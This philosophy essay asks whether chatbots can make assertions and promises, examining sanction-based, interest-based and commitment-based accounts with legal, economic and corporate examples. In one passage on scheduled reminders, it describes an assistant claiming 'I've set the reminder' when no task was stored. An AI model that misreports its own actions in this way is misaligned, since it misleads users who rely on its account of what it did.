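A dying man who names his attacker also asserts something, and he may still be open to sanction. English courts have long admitted such statements as evidence. In *R v Woodcock* (1789), the court reasoned that a person at the point of death has no motive left for lying and that his situation binds him as an oath would. An oath at that time meant answering to God, so the court in effect thought he faced the gravest sanction. Even a man who expects no judgement after death can foresee that, if he lies, people may find out and think worse of him, though he will not be able to respond. Some philosophers hold that losing one's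 good name after death is bad for the person who has died.

In a stricter case, there is no later verdict. Two miners are trapped with only minutes to live, and one confesses to the other that he stole the strike fund years before. He has thereby asserted that he did it. Nobody will ever check. His friend may believe him or not for a few minutes, but no record will form that the speaker could respond to or suffer from.

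An absolute ruler who announces a good harvest while the granaries are empty is lying, and therefore asserting. His subjects cannot punish him, but they can silently keep track of how accurate he is. The sanction Butlin and Viebahn have in mind is a loss of credibility, and power protects him less from that than from courts. If nobody believes him, he will be in trouble when he needs a besieged city to believe that his army is coming. The sensitivity and interest conditions both fail only if he can get everything he wants by force and pays no attention to what anyone believes.

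Rulers also provide some evidence on the other side, since public claims can change character when nobody may question them. In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen described official praise of Hafez al-Assad in Syria, which included calling him the country's "premier pharmacist". Hardly anyone believed it, and the regime required only that people act as if they did. A person who repeats such a line shows obedience and probably doesn't put it forward as true. This suggests that assertion needs some general practice of checking and challenging what people say. But the slogans would have been just as empty if Assad had cared deeply about his credibility, because nobody could treat them as claims to assess.

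The hardest case for the interest condition is a speaker who doesn't care about her reputation. A woman who has lived alone on a mountain for years tells a passing hiker that the bridge ahead is down. She asserts it, and he can remember whether she was right. She fails the interest condition if a loss is bad for someone only when she minds it. But if a loss can be bad for someone who doesn't mind it, her credibility may still matter to her welfare, because one day she may need a rescue team to believe her. Suppose, then, she will never need anyone. She still has interests, such as keeping warm, but losing credibility damages none of them.

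### Belonging to a practice

The argument requires only that a speaker can be sanctioned, so a single statement that escapes penalty does not refute it. The dying man meets this requirement because he was open to sanction all his life. The hermit is permanently indifferent to sanctions, so a defender needs to say more about her. The most promising answer is that she speaks within a practice where sanctions generally apply.

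The jurist Hans Kelsen held that a legal rule can be valid even where it has no effect, provided that the legal order as a whole is by and large effective. A thief who will never be caught has still broken the law, but the penal code of a vanished empire no longer binds anyone. Similarly, the norms of assertion might apply to the hermit because most people do lose something when others stop believing them.

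This deals with all the human cases, but it may also admit the chatbot. Chatbots answer in ordinary English, most speakers of which have something to lose, and their users check the answers, complain about mistakes and warn each other. If the norms apply to the hermit because the practice is generally effective, the defender must explain why they don't apply to the chatbot for the same reason, and that requires a rule for who belongs to the practice.

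The rule might require a speaker to belong to a certain kind of being. Schlangen (2025), in the slides of a keynote lecture, sets out an argument that assertion requires personhood, which language models lack, so they do not assert. A personhood requirement would allow that the hermit can assert and deny that the chatbot can. But the hermit belongs to many kinds, including speakers of English and creatures who don't care what anyone thinks of them, and a defender of the rule must say why personhood is the kind that matters.

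A rule based on the speaker's history does slightly worse. The hermit learned to talk among people whose disbelief could hurt her. A language model learned from text by writers who mostly had something to lose, and then from human raters' scores. A defender of the rule can only reply that low scores never hurt the model.

Capacity is a better basis for membership. The hermit might come to care about being believed after a winter in a village, whereas a chatbot, on this view, could not come to care. That difference may well be real, but the requirement is then that a speaker have interests, and the argument from sanction depends on a separate argument that a speaker must care about something.

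Many theologians have held that God is impassible, so that nothing creatures do can harm him. People who believe in such a God also believe that he has told human beings things and made them promises, and they do not seem to be misusing the word "told". Their idea makes sense even to someone who does not believe in God. The hermit at least belongs to a species whose members usually have credibility to protect, but this God does not. Most of these believers think that God cares, however, so the example is evidence against requiring a speaker to be vulnerable, but it leaves open whether a speaker must care.

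### Companies

Between about 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen told American customers and regulators that its diesel cars met emission limits. But the cars' software detected official tests and applied full emission controls only during them. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Volkswagen seems to have asserted something false and been punished for it, although a company feels nothing. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, is supposed to have complained that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick.

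Companies appear to meet the conditions easily. Customers and lenders keep track of what a company says, managers respond to its reputation, and losing that reputation can ruin the company. If losing credibility can be bad for a company, a speaker can be open to sanction without being conscious. Whether companies show this depends on whether the speaker is the company itself or the people who speak for it.

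Jennifer Lackey argues in *Group Assertion* (2018) that the group itself makes the assertion when a spokesperson speaks for it. In her central kind of case, the spokesperson has authority to speak for the group on some subject and speaks in that role. The group may then assert something that no individual asserts, because the spokesperson is not giving her own word. Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), explains such announcements without an additional agent. On his account, the spokesperson's words count as the group's because the members sustain a rule that gives her this role, and the announcement expresses their agency.

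On Ludwig's account, companies don't give us an example of an unfeeling speaker, because the people behind the announcement can lose money or their jobs and worry about it. On Lackey's account, the company is the speaker, and one can describe its losses without mentioning feelings. A company has aims and procedures for pursuing them, it acts to protect its credibility, and a collapse of trust frustrates those aims. But one can also take "bad for Volkswagen" as shorthand for "bad for Volkswagen's shareholders and staff". We can't tell which description is right by looking at real companies, because they always have people in them.

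Suppose that software runs a chain of vending machines, with its own bank account and no owners or employees, and spends any surplus on staying in business. It publishes the ingredients of its snacks. When customers stop believing the labels, sales fall, and the software starts checking its suppliers more carefully. If sales fall far enough, the business closes. If closure is bad for this business in the same sense as for any other, then being open to sanction does not require consciousness, and an AI agent whose budget depended on its reputation could be open to sanction too. If there is nobody for whom the closure could be bad, then Volkswagen meets the interest condition only through its people.

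Chatbots can borrow interests in this way too. When a chatbot gives bad answers, its developer may lose customers, and the developer's engineers may change the next version. The process is slower than when a spokesperson embarrasses her company, but it also involves a record, a response and people who bear a loss. But unlike Volkswagen's managers, who are part of the company, the engineers are not part of the chatbot, so if borrowed interests make anyone a speaker here, it may be the developer.

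The example of companies doesn't show that being open to sanction is enough for assertion, either. Volkswagen had engineers and lawyers who understood its claims and could defend or withdraw them. The vending business has nobody like that, and it is much less clear that its labels are assertions by anyone.

### Toddlers and proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne accept that chatbots fail the interest condition but deny that this settles whether chatbots can assert. They object that outright rejections of chatbot assertion, including Butlin and Viebahn's, do not explain why chatbots seem to assert. Chatbots also appear to ask questions, issue warnings, quote and play parts, and people rely on the difference between assertion and these other acts when they complain that a chatbot "hallucinates". They mean that it has presented a falsehood as fact, and they do not make this complaint about a false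 sentence in a short story they asked for.

In 2023, Fintan Mallory proposed an explanation that doesn't require chatbots to assert anything. He thinks users engage in make-believe, with the chatbot as a prop, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that, on this account, a chatbot differs from a pocket calculator only in being a more effective prop. They think chatbots come closer than calculators to human linguistic agency in substance as well as in appearance.

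They place chatbots in a separate category, that of proto-asserters, which have only some of the features characteristic of assertion, or have them only in a limited and faltering way. They compare chatbots to a child learning to walk. An infant who manages a few hesitant steps is on her way to being a walker, and there may be no fact about whether she is one yet.

Children go through a similar stage when they learn to speak. A toddler who is asked what she did today says "zoo!", and the adult works out that she went to the zoo. If her older brother gave the same answer, he would be asserting that he went to the zoo, but it is less clear that she is asserting anything. She may have a confused idea of what the word means, and she is still developing the ability to follow what other people know and believe. She is not sensitive to her reputation as adults are, although she can learn from correction,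 such as when a carer tells her that the animal in the picture is a rhinoceros and not a dinosaur.

Young children do have some grasp of the norms. Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello tested this in *Done wrong or said wrong?* (2009), using scenes in which one character's words did not match another character's action. The children tended to fault the character who acted for disobeying if the words were an order, and to fault the speaker if the words were a statement about the action. The experiment tested how children judge other speakers and did not test whether anyone could sanction the children. But a child who protests that a puppet has said something false is already taking part in the practice as a hearer, and it would be strange if she could not yet make claims of her own.

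Williams and Bayne also say that there is no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for young children. This is doubtful, since a two-year-old who says that her ear hurts gets no help if nobody believes her. She probably meets the interest condition, at least about things that matter to her, but has trouble with the sensitivity condition. The reverse may be true of a chatbot. Williams and Bayne acknowledge that toddlers and chatbots have different profiles and think that toddlers are plausibly closer to full assertion. Still, the difference weakens the comparison on the point that Butlin and Viebahn emphasize, because the toddler example shows that a speaker can lack sophistication, not that it can lack interests.

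The case for partial satisfaction is stronger for other requirements. A blind person can partly grasp the concept of red by knowing how it relates to other concepts, and Williams and Bayne think that a chatbot can partly grasp many concepts in the same way. For beliefs, they cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on two models from Meta's LLaMA family. As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and the researchers found directions in these numbers that tracked whether the sentence was true. Shifting the numbers along those directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, so the internal state affected what the models did as well as tracking truth. Other researchers urge caution about calling such states beliefs, though they treat the question as open. The studies of reasoning about other minds that Williams and Bayne could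 cite in 2024 found brittle abilities. If later models do better, they come closer to meeting that requirement.

A thermometer meets the tracking and sensitivity conditions, so it seems to have some of the features of assertion and to count as a proto-asserter. This threatens to make the view trivial. Williams and Bayne reply that a thermometer lacks nearly all the other features. It cannot defend or explain a reading, it does not switch between stating and pretending, and it has nothing like a belief or an intention. They add that if it were given these abilities, the intuition that it could not even proto-assert would weaken. But a thermometer with these abilities would be a chatbot that can measure temperature, so the example cannot settle the dispute about chatbots for either side.

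Mitchell Green and Jan Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, doubt that anything can be a speech act only to some degree. Promising, asserting, appointing and betting are, in their words, "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". If someone offers a bet and nobody accepts it, for example, he has not partly made a bet. A speech act can be all-or-nothing even if its ingredients come in degrees, just as two people are either married or not, however well they understand their vows.

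An all-or-nothing notion can still have borderline cases. It may be unclear on which day a child made her first promise, but that does not mean she spent a month making partial ones. Green and Michel can therefore accept that toddlers are borderline cases without accepting degrees of assertion. Williams and Bayne need more than borderline cases, because they treat proto-assertion as a separate category, related to assertion roughly as toddling is to walking. They also need interests to be only one of many features that bring a system closer to asserting. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that nothing without interests can assert, a system that lacks interests is no closer to asserting even if it has every other feature.

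The category also leaves open whether a listener may hold the speaker responsible for a false statement. Adults correct a toddler who says "zoo!" after a day at home, but they don't accuse her of breaking her word, and if they need to know where she was, they ask her father. If chatbots belong in the same category, the visitor may correct the chatbot about the museum's hours, and it may respond appropriately, but it does not follow that he may hold it responsible for his lost morning.

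### Is the theory too human?

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suspect that the trouble lies in current theories of assertion. They call these theories "parochial" and "too anthropocentric", meaning that philosophers have built accidental features of human communication into them. They predict that abstracting from these features will yield a notion of assertion that fits machine-learning systems.

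Williams and Bayne think this is unlikely to succeed. Someone would have to develop the more abstract theory and show that it is better than existing ones by standards both sides accept, and Cappelen and Dever do neither. Williams and Bayne are also unconvinced that existing theories are too human-centred, and they doubt that the best theory would count current chatbots as full asserters. Choosing a notion of assertion because it fits machines would prove little, since a sufficiently abstract notion would fit even a fuel gauge.

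The charge of anthropocentrism has some force against the interest condition. The condition is not crudely anthropocentric, since it does not mention human beings and an animal or a future machine could meet it. But Cappelen and Dever suspected that theorists mistake what usually accompanies human assertion for what assertion requires, and the hermit example suggests that a personal interest in being believed usually accompanies assertion without being required for it. Marsili's definition already leaves out interests, although a chatbot might still fail to undertake the commitments it requires.

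Marsili takes the variety of theories as a reason not to look for a single verdict. In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, a talk abstract, he argues that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertoric force to different degrees. This would explain why people feel that chatbots can assert in some sense but not in another. Unlike Williams and Bayne, he does not need a new category between asserting and not asserting, because the mixed verdict comes from using several conceptions at once.

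Leighton also thinks that the verdict depends on the framework, and he proposes a way to work without choosing one. He adapts it from the philosopher of science Arthur Fine, who noticed that realists and anti-realists about science rely on the same theories and disagree only about what to add to them. Leighton thinks that theorists of language likewise agree on a core: people coordinate using words, draw inferences from them, respond to them in ways that are sensitive to norms, and repair misunderstandings. He would add a further requirement only if it helps with a particular purpose. We can explain how the visitor plans his Sunday around a chatbot's answer without supposing that the chatbot has anything to lose, but requiring a speaker to have interests might be useful for deciding whether anyone could reasonably blame the chatbot.

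The supposedly shared core is not quite neutral, because a theorist who thinks that assertion requires exposure to sanction can agree that chatbots do everything on Leighton's list and still deny that this is enough for taking part in the practice. Leighton concludes only that language models are responsive to norms, because they adjust and repair what they produce. He denies that they own those norms, which would require treating their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable. Butlin and Viebahn could accept this description without giving up their argument. But owning a norm differs from having an interest in one's credibility. The rat does not treat its signal as a commitment, even though it has a great deal to lose if the signal is wrong. The hermit has no credibility that she needs to protect, but she can stand by her claim about the bridge and correct it if she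 was wrong.

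## Promises and standing commitments without a cost for breaking them

One might expect penalties to matter more for promises than for claims, because a promise leaves the speaker time to go back on it. A hermit who tells a hiker that the bridge is down has nothing more to do once she has said it. If she promises to hang a lamp on the bridge every night for a week, she could decide to stay home on any of the seven nights.

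Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that the bonds of words have their strength "from Feare of some evill consequence upon the rupture" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises*, 2008). He argued that where no power can compel people to keep an agreement, any reasonable suspicion makes it void, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. In his account, a person creates a promise by an act of will, the transfer of a right, and fear of punishment gives her the reason to keep it. On this view, a chatbot that fears nothing would have no such reason, even if it could make a promise.

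A case that philosophers used against utilitarians in the mid-twentieth century also counts against Hobbes. Two people are alone on a desert island, and one promises to carry out the other's dying wishes. The survivor gets home. Nobody else heard the promise and nobody will punish him for breaking it, yet most people think he ought to keep it.

### What a promise gives the other person

Most later accounts leave punishment out. Joseph Raz and David Owens hold that people can create obligations by declaring that they are doing so, and that a person who makes a promise uses this power to give someone else a right. If Ann promises Ben a lift home, Ben gains the authority to require her to drive him or to release her. Owens thinks people want such authority for its own sake, apart from any wish to know what the other person will do. David Hume had compared this supposed power to transubstantiation,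 because a form of words is meant to change what a person must do. Raz answers that people have the power because it is valuable for them to have it.

Owens and Raz differ over whose interests explain the power to promise. Owens appeals to Ben's interest in having a say over what Ann does. A museum visitor could have the same interest in what a chatbot does on Saturday. Raz appeals mainly to the interests of the promisor, who gains more control over her own life by being able to bind herself to others. A chatbot without interests would not benefit in this way. But Raz thinks institutions can also have the power to promise, and says that its value then needs a somewhat different explanation. A defender of chatbot promises could similarly try to explain the power's value by what users gain when a system can bind itself.

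According to Raz, a promise also changes how the promisor should deliberate. It gives her a reason to do what she promised and a second reason to disregard most considerations against doing it. If Ann finds on the way to the car that she would rather stay at the party, she should not weigh that preference against the promise. She has both reasons even if nobody can penalise her for breaking it.

Scanlon's encyclopedia article *Promising* (1998) contrasts two explanations of why people should keep promises. Many philosophers appeal to the rules of a social practice, and others think that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. Scanlon's own explanation is of the second kind. Suppose that Ann voluntarily leads Ben to expect a lift, knows that he wants to be assured of it, and acts in order to assure him, with good reason to think that she has succeeded.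 If all of this is out in the open between them, she must drive him unless he releases her or she has some special justification. Otherwise she wrongs him, even if he loses nothing except his justified expectation. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor, does require a further loss, but to Ben rather than to Ann.

Margaret Gilbert holds that a promise is a joint commitment. Ann and Ben together commit themselves, as a body, to a plan in which Ann does the driving. To create this commitment, each must openly express readiness to be committed along with the other, and both must know that they have done so. Here too, Ann's commitment does not depend on what will happen to her if she drives off alone.

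A lack of interests matters most directly on John Rawls's account, which treats promising as an institution with rules and derives the duty to keep a promise from fairness. People must do their part in a just institution if they have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used it to further their interests. A person who breaks her promises while relying on other people's is a free rider. A system with no interests has not benefited from the institution of promising, so it cannot free-ride on it, and Rawls's argument gives no reason why it should do its part. The system's developer does benefit, since it sells subscriptions partly because people rely on the product's reminders.

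Of these accounts, only Hobbes's makes the threat of punishment a condition of being bound. The others set conditions that a chatbot may fail to meet for different reasons. Scanlon's promisor must know what the other person wants and aim to assure him, and Gilbert's must be ready to take part in a joint commitment. Owens, quoted in Liberman (2020), says that people use the power to promise by "intentionally communicating the intention of hereby so doing". These conditions don't require sincerity. Someone who promises a lift while planning to slip away early is still bound by her promise, and her plan only makes matters worse. On these accounts, a chatbot need not intend to send the reminder when it promises to, but it must at least intend the visitor to take it as committing itself to something.

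### When other people should believe a promise

Economists and strategists usually ask whether a promise is credible, meaning whether the other party has good reason to expect it to be kept. Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, notes that law textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company that creditors could not take to court. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him but may have no way to make the promise convincing. The prisoner might have to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked.

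The size of the necessary penalty is easy to work out in a simple case. An art dealer promises to hold a painting until Friday, and on Wednesday another buyer offers her 30 more than the agreed price. If she sells, she can say that the painting was damaged, and the first customer will find out the truth half the time. Let *P* be the penalty when he does. Selling gains her 30 and costs her ½ × *P* on average, so a dealer who cares only about her own expected gain keeps the promise only if ½ × *P* is greater than 30, which means that *P* must exceed 60. If the customer would find out only one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 300. In general it must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. (If a dealer who is caught also has to give up the extra 30, a penalty above 30 is enough in the original case.)

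The penalty can come from the customer instead of a court. Suppose the customer brings the dealer a profit of 15 a year, would otherwise have stayed five more years, and leaves for good if he finds out. She then stands to lose 75, which is enough to deter her. Schelling thinks many agreements hold because each side values future dealings more than what it could gain by cheating now. He also suggests splitting a large exchange into small ones. Two people who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may both be afraid to go first. If they take turns giving small amounts, each can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than one instalment.

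A user who asks a chatbot to send a reminder will notice if none arrives. But if the chatbot says "I won't keep a record of this conversation", the user has almost no way to check, so only an enormous penalty would deter a breach. The penalty would also have to fall on a party that cares about it and controls the records, which in practice means the developer.

Words can be informative without any penalty for lying if the speaker's interests are close enough to the hearer's. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved this in 1982 for what economists call cheap talk, messages that the hearer cannot verify and that do not themselves affect either party's payoff. Suppose that a museum queue could take anything from 0 to 100 minutes, with every length equally likely. A guide knows the length and wants a visitor to plan for 10 minutes more than the truth. If she gave exact figures, she would add 10,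 he would learn to subtract it, and she would then add more. But she can reliably tell him whether the wait is above or below 30 minutes. He would plan for 65 minutes if she said above and 15 if she said below. When the true wait is exactly 30, she wants him to plan for 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so she has no reason to misreport a longer or shorter wait. If she wanted him to overestimate by 25 minutes or more, he could learn nothing from her. Their model concerns claims about facts, but a promise can similarly be believed without a threat if the speaker will have no reason to break it when the time comes.

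A speaker can also be reliable despite having such a reason to break a promise. Imagine a second dealer who never sells a painting she has promised to hold, whatever anyone offers, even though she would suffer no penalty for selling it. A customer who knows this can rely on her as confidently as on a self-interested dealer facing a penalty of 61. An economist may reply that the second dealer does face a cost, namely guilt, which outweighs the 30. That may be true of her. But if a program holds the paintings and has no procedure for releasing them early, saying that it faces a very high cost for breaking promises adds nothing to saying that it will not break them.

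Customers can often see penalties, which is an advantage because a dishonest dealer can talk just like an honest one. If eight dealers in ten have the fixed disposition to keep promises and nobody can tell which, a customer with no penalty to rely on should expect a broken promise one time in five when a better offer comes. If the penalty is above 60, he doesn't need to know which kind of dealer he has met. A software developer, by contrast, can run the same program thousands of times and count the failures before anyone depends on it. Language models need such tests more than the simple program does, because nobody can determine their dispositions from their weights. Researchers have begun to test how language models keep promises in games.

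A promisor can be credible without being bound. People rely on an alarm clock without thinking that it owes them anything. Scanlon discusses the opposite case, a profligate friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accounts of promising based on expectations have trouble explaining why he would be obliged to keep it. But it would be odd if he could escape his obligations by breaking enough of them.

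### The promisor who is never tempted

One could still argue that a speaker truly holds a commitment only if it would keep that commitment when doing so meant losing something. By that standard, a system with nothing to lose could send reminders on time for years without ever holding a commitment.

"Commitment" has a psychological sense that makes this plausible. Michael's *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment* contrasts Agnes, who has told Sam she will pick him up at the airport, with Roger, who is committed to birdwatching. Roger spends time and money on his hobby and resists alternatives to it, but he owes it to nobody. We measure commitment like his by what he would give up for it. Agnes has an obligation to Sam whether she dreads the drive or enjoys it.

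The sociologist Howard Becker explained commitment through what he called side bets. A person makes a side bet by tying other interests to a consistent line of conduct. For example, a man who has told all his colleagues that he is giving up smoking would be embarrassed if they saw him with a cigarette. A system with no interests cannot make a side bet. But Becker presented side bets as one mechanism that keeps people's behaviour consistent, which allows for others, such as habit or not wanting anything else.

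Suppose a woman promises to water her neighbour's tomatoes for a fortnight. She loves the garden, has no other plans and never feels like staying at home. The neighbour has the same right to her help as if she hated gardening, and he could reasonably complain if she forgot. If she waters them as agreed, she has kept her promise, even though she gave up nothing to do it. So neither being bound by a promise nor keeping one requires a sacrifice.

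A defender can fall back on the weaker claim that she held the commitment because she would have gone even if the weather had been bad or a friend had offered her theatre tickets. This is more plausible, but it no longer requires that she ever bear a cost. It also leaves open what the corresponding test would be for a system to which bad weather and theatre tickets make no difference.

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes an account of commitment that refers to difficulties instead of suffering. He argues that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it can keep doing as well as its limitations allow over at least some range of changes in those limitations. A limitation is any physical fact about the system that impedes its performance, such as a person's hunger or the amount of text a language model can take in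 at once. The strength of a commitment depends on which limitations defeat it. His examples include a vegan who will eat meat when she is very hungry and nothing else is available, one who gives in only when starving on a desert island, and one who would rather die.

Fleig-Goldstein counts one commitment as stronger than another only if everything that defeats the stronger also defeats the weaker, and something else defeats only the weaker. If one vegan gives in only to hunger and another only to social awkwardness, neither commitment is stronger by this definition. He also distinguishes a person who eats meat on the island and thinks it wrong from one whose principle allows it in an emergency. More willpower would change what the first person does but not what the second does, because the second was already living up to her principle.

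An experimenter could test the reminder in this way by blocking notifications on the visitor's phone on Saturday morning. Suppose one assistant tries once and stops, while another notices the failure and sends an email. The second does better, and the experimenter can see the difference without either assistant having to suffer. Standing commitments, which have no single due date, could be tested similarly. If an assistant says that it will never give out the visitor's address, testers can see whether it still refuses after a long conversation or when another instruction conflicts with the commitment.

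But the test seems to fit a commitment like Roger's better than one like Agnes's. Fleig-Goldstein says that a system with the right capacity for winning at chess has a normative commitment to winning. A chess program that changes how it searches when it is short of time might meet the condition to some degree, but it doesn't owe it to its opponent to win. Agnes owes Sam the drive to the airport, which is why he can release her from it. How persistently an assistant pursues the goal of sending the visitor a reminder isn't enough to show whether it owes the visitor one.

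A deeper objection is that commitments exist only because people are liable to waver. The ethicist Margaret Farley writes in *A Remedy and a Wager* that their primary purpose is to provide some reliability in the actions of "free persons whose wills are shakable". She thinks commitment implies that one might fail to do what one intends. Immanuel Kant similarly held that "ought" does not apply to a holy will, which can want only what is right. Schelling says that parties need a promise when an agreement leaves some incentive to cheat. If a chatbot has no reason to withhold the reminder, it may seem that it has no use for promises and that the visitor needs only an accurate forecast that a message will come.

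The example of the woman with the tomatoes answers part of this objection, since she could still have failed by forgetting. Assistants also fail, through outages and misunderstood dates, so they are unlike a holy will. A forecast also lacks what Owens thinks people want from a promise. A visitor who has only a forecast has learned something about Saturday, but he has no right to insist on the reminder and nobody to release from an obligation. The remaining difficulty is Farley's reference to free persons. If being bound requires a will that could choose otherwise, an assistant may not meet the condition, even though its messages sometimes fail to arrive. But this condition is about the kind of agent that can promise, and an agent could meet it without facing any penalty.

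### Memory, control and a lasting promisor

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) raises more practical doubts about chatbot promises. They discuss promises as commissives, J. L. Austin's term for speech acts that commit the speaker to a future course of action. A chatbot may promise to help if the user's bicycle breaks down, but they write that the promise "seems destined to fail" if the chatbot doesn't understand what this involves or have the capacity to do it. They are particularly doubtful about systems that lack memory or have only an episodic grasp of what they said earlier.

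Kasirzadeh and Gabriel confuse making a promise with keeping it when they say that the validity of a commissive, such as a promise, depends on whether the speaker honours it. A man who promises to help a cyclist and then stays in bed has still made a promise, which is why the cyclist can complain. A chatbot's missing capacities bear instead on whether it is in a position to promise. Someone who knows that he has no tools, no transport and no way of receiving a call is in no position to promise roadside help, and a chatbot that could never act after the conversation ended would be in that position with every promise.

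Memory matters for the same reason. A person who forgets a promise is still bound by it, so staying bound doesn't require remembering. But a promisor needs some way for the promise to guide what she does when the time comes, even if it isn't her own memory. A forgetful woman who writes every appointment in a diary and checks it each morning can promise to telephone on Saturday, and so can a man with severe amnesia if his carer will reliably put a note of it in front of him.

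Some assistants now have something like the diary. OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT in January 2025, and Google introduced scheduled actions for Gemini later that year. In a typical design, when the visitor asks for a reminder, the model issues a command that stores a time and an instruction in a database. On Saturday a separate program reads the entry and sends a message or runs the model again with the instruction in its input. Memory features similarly feed stored notes into later conversations.

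With such a feature, "I will remind you on Saturday" can be well founded. But the model can also produce that sentence without issuing a command, or after issuing one with the wrong date. If the assistant then adds "I've set the reminder", it says something false that the visitor could discover immediately by checking his task list. If it says only "I will remind you", he may not find out until Saturday has passed without a reminder. A sensible design would let the model produce the sentence only after the database has confirmed the entry. This would make the promise better founded, but it wouldn't settle who makes it.

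An assistant that has stored a task for Saturday still has limited control over whether the task gets done. The developer may withdraw the feature, or the user's subscription may lapse. People's control is limited too, and a promise to phone someone allows for being in hospital. The assistant's position is unusual because another party can decide at any moment, for its own reasons, that the promised act will not happen. A museum clerk who promises that the doors will open early is in a similar position, because only the director can decide that, but she can properly promise to ask him. An assistant might likewise be able to promise what its own tools do, as long as the developer keeps them running.

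Control also includes dealing with new information. Michael draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that an intention settles a question so that a person can plan the details. If Frank has chosen the cinema over the theatre, he shouldn't reopen the matter when he picks a metro line, but he may be right to reconsider if the line to the cinema is closed. A simple scheduler never reconsiders, so it will remind the visitor to get up for a museum that announced on Friday that it would be shut. A model that starts afresh on Saturday could check the museum's website and mention the closure. It could also decide that he probably doesn't want the message any more, in which case the earlier sentence has settled very little. Raz's account suggests that the model may act on news that would excuse a person or lead the visitor to release it, but should not otherwise reconsider whether the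 reminder is worth sending.

Finally, whoever made the promise on Thursday, or someone who takes over the obligation, has to act on Saturday. If the developer replaces the model in between, the new model receives the stored instruction and sends the message, and the visitor probably notices nothing. If "I" referred to Thursday's model, a different model has done what that one promised. If it referred to the assistant attached to the visitor's account, with its name, notes and list of tasks, the promisor still exists, with one part replaced.

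Human institutions cope with such changes all the time. A new government has to honour treaties that its predecessor signed, because the state made them and the new government acts for the same state. A daughter, by contrast, does not have to keep her late father's promise to coach the village football team, even if she inherits his diary and reads the entry. Access to the record does not make her the promisor. For the new model to be bound, it would have to act for something that made the promise and still exists. The assistant attached to the account is one candidate and the company is another. (Which of them could lose anything by a broken promise is a separate question.)

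Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that promises, like assertions and orders, always generate commitments and entitlements, even when a chatbot makes them. Such commitments are owed to a particular person, so if a chatbot promises a visitor a reminder and never sends it, the visitor has a complaint but may find nobody who answers for it. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap, and he does not think treating the chatbot as someone else's proxy can close it.

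One could also argue from the absence of a commitment to the absence of a promise. An actor who says "I will remind you on Saturday" on stage commits herself to nothing, and Löhr would presumably say that she has not promised. If promises always generate commitments, then anyone who doubts that the chatbot or anybody else is bound has the same reason to doubt that a promise was made. In that case, the product failed, but nobody broke a promise to the visitor. To show that there is a gap, Löhr needs a reason to count the sentence as a promise without assuming that it binds somebody. Scanlon's conditions might supply one if the chatbot, or the company through it, deliberately assured the visitor of something he wanted. If the company did so, the promise would have an identifiable promisor.

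## The argument that a speaker must care about something

Some philosophers think a chatbot is not a proper speaker because it doesn't care about anything. On their view, penalties from users would not change this, however frequent, because the penalties wouldn't matter to it either. By contrast, a hermit who warns a hiker about a bridge presumably cares whether he falls into the ravine, even though she doesn't care about her reputation.

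In his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", John Haugeland gave this view its slogan: "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". The language programs of that time worked from rules and facts that programmers had typed in, and Haugeland asked what else a reader needs.

### Why a reader might need a self-image

Understanding some sentences requires ordinary knowledge. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", grammar does not settle whether "it" is the raincoat or the bathtub, but readers choose the raincoat because they know that wet coats drip. Other passages require a grasp of the whole situation. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes, reproduces Haugeland's example of Khoja, who sees the moon in a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock and then comes loose,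 so he falls on his back, sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. Readers have to infer that he is mistaken, because the story never states it.

Haugeland thought that understanding some stories takes more than knowledge. His example was a friend whose white rat followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful, and a translator can choose the right one only by seeing that the woman was embarrassed. Haugeland held that only a being whose self-image can be damaged knows what embarrassment is. He concluded that real reading requires a reader who cares about its own identity as an "enduring whole".

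But a reader can recognise embarrassment without being able to feel it, just as someone who has never been jealous can follow *Othello*. Haugeland's test for understanding now also counts against his argument. As Lancaster University describes it, the test is whether a machine can use a text to answer the questions that competent people could use it to answer. A current chatbot can explain why the rat story is funny and is likely to pick a German word for "embarrassed", such as *verlegen*, so either it has a self-image or choosing the right word does not require one.

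Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, accepts that language models now handle the raincoat sentence and much harder ones. He defends Haugeland by reading him as holding a "transformative" view, on which caring changes the nature of all the other abilities, so a person's reading and a machine's processing differ in kind even when they lead to the same answers. He rejects "additive" views, which treat human understanding as what the machine does plus an extra ability, caring, without which answers would be worse.

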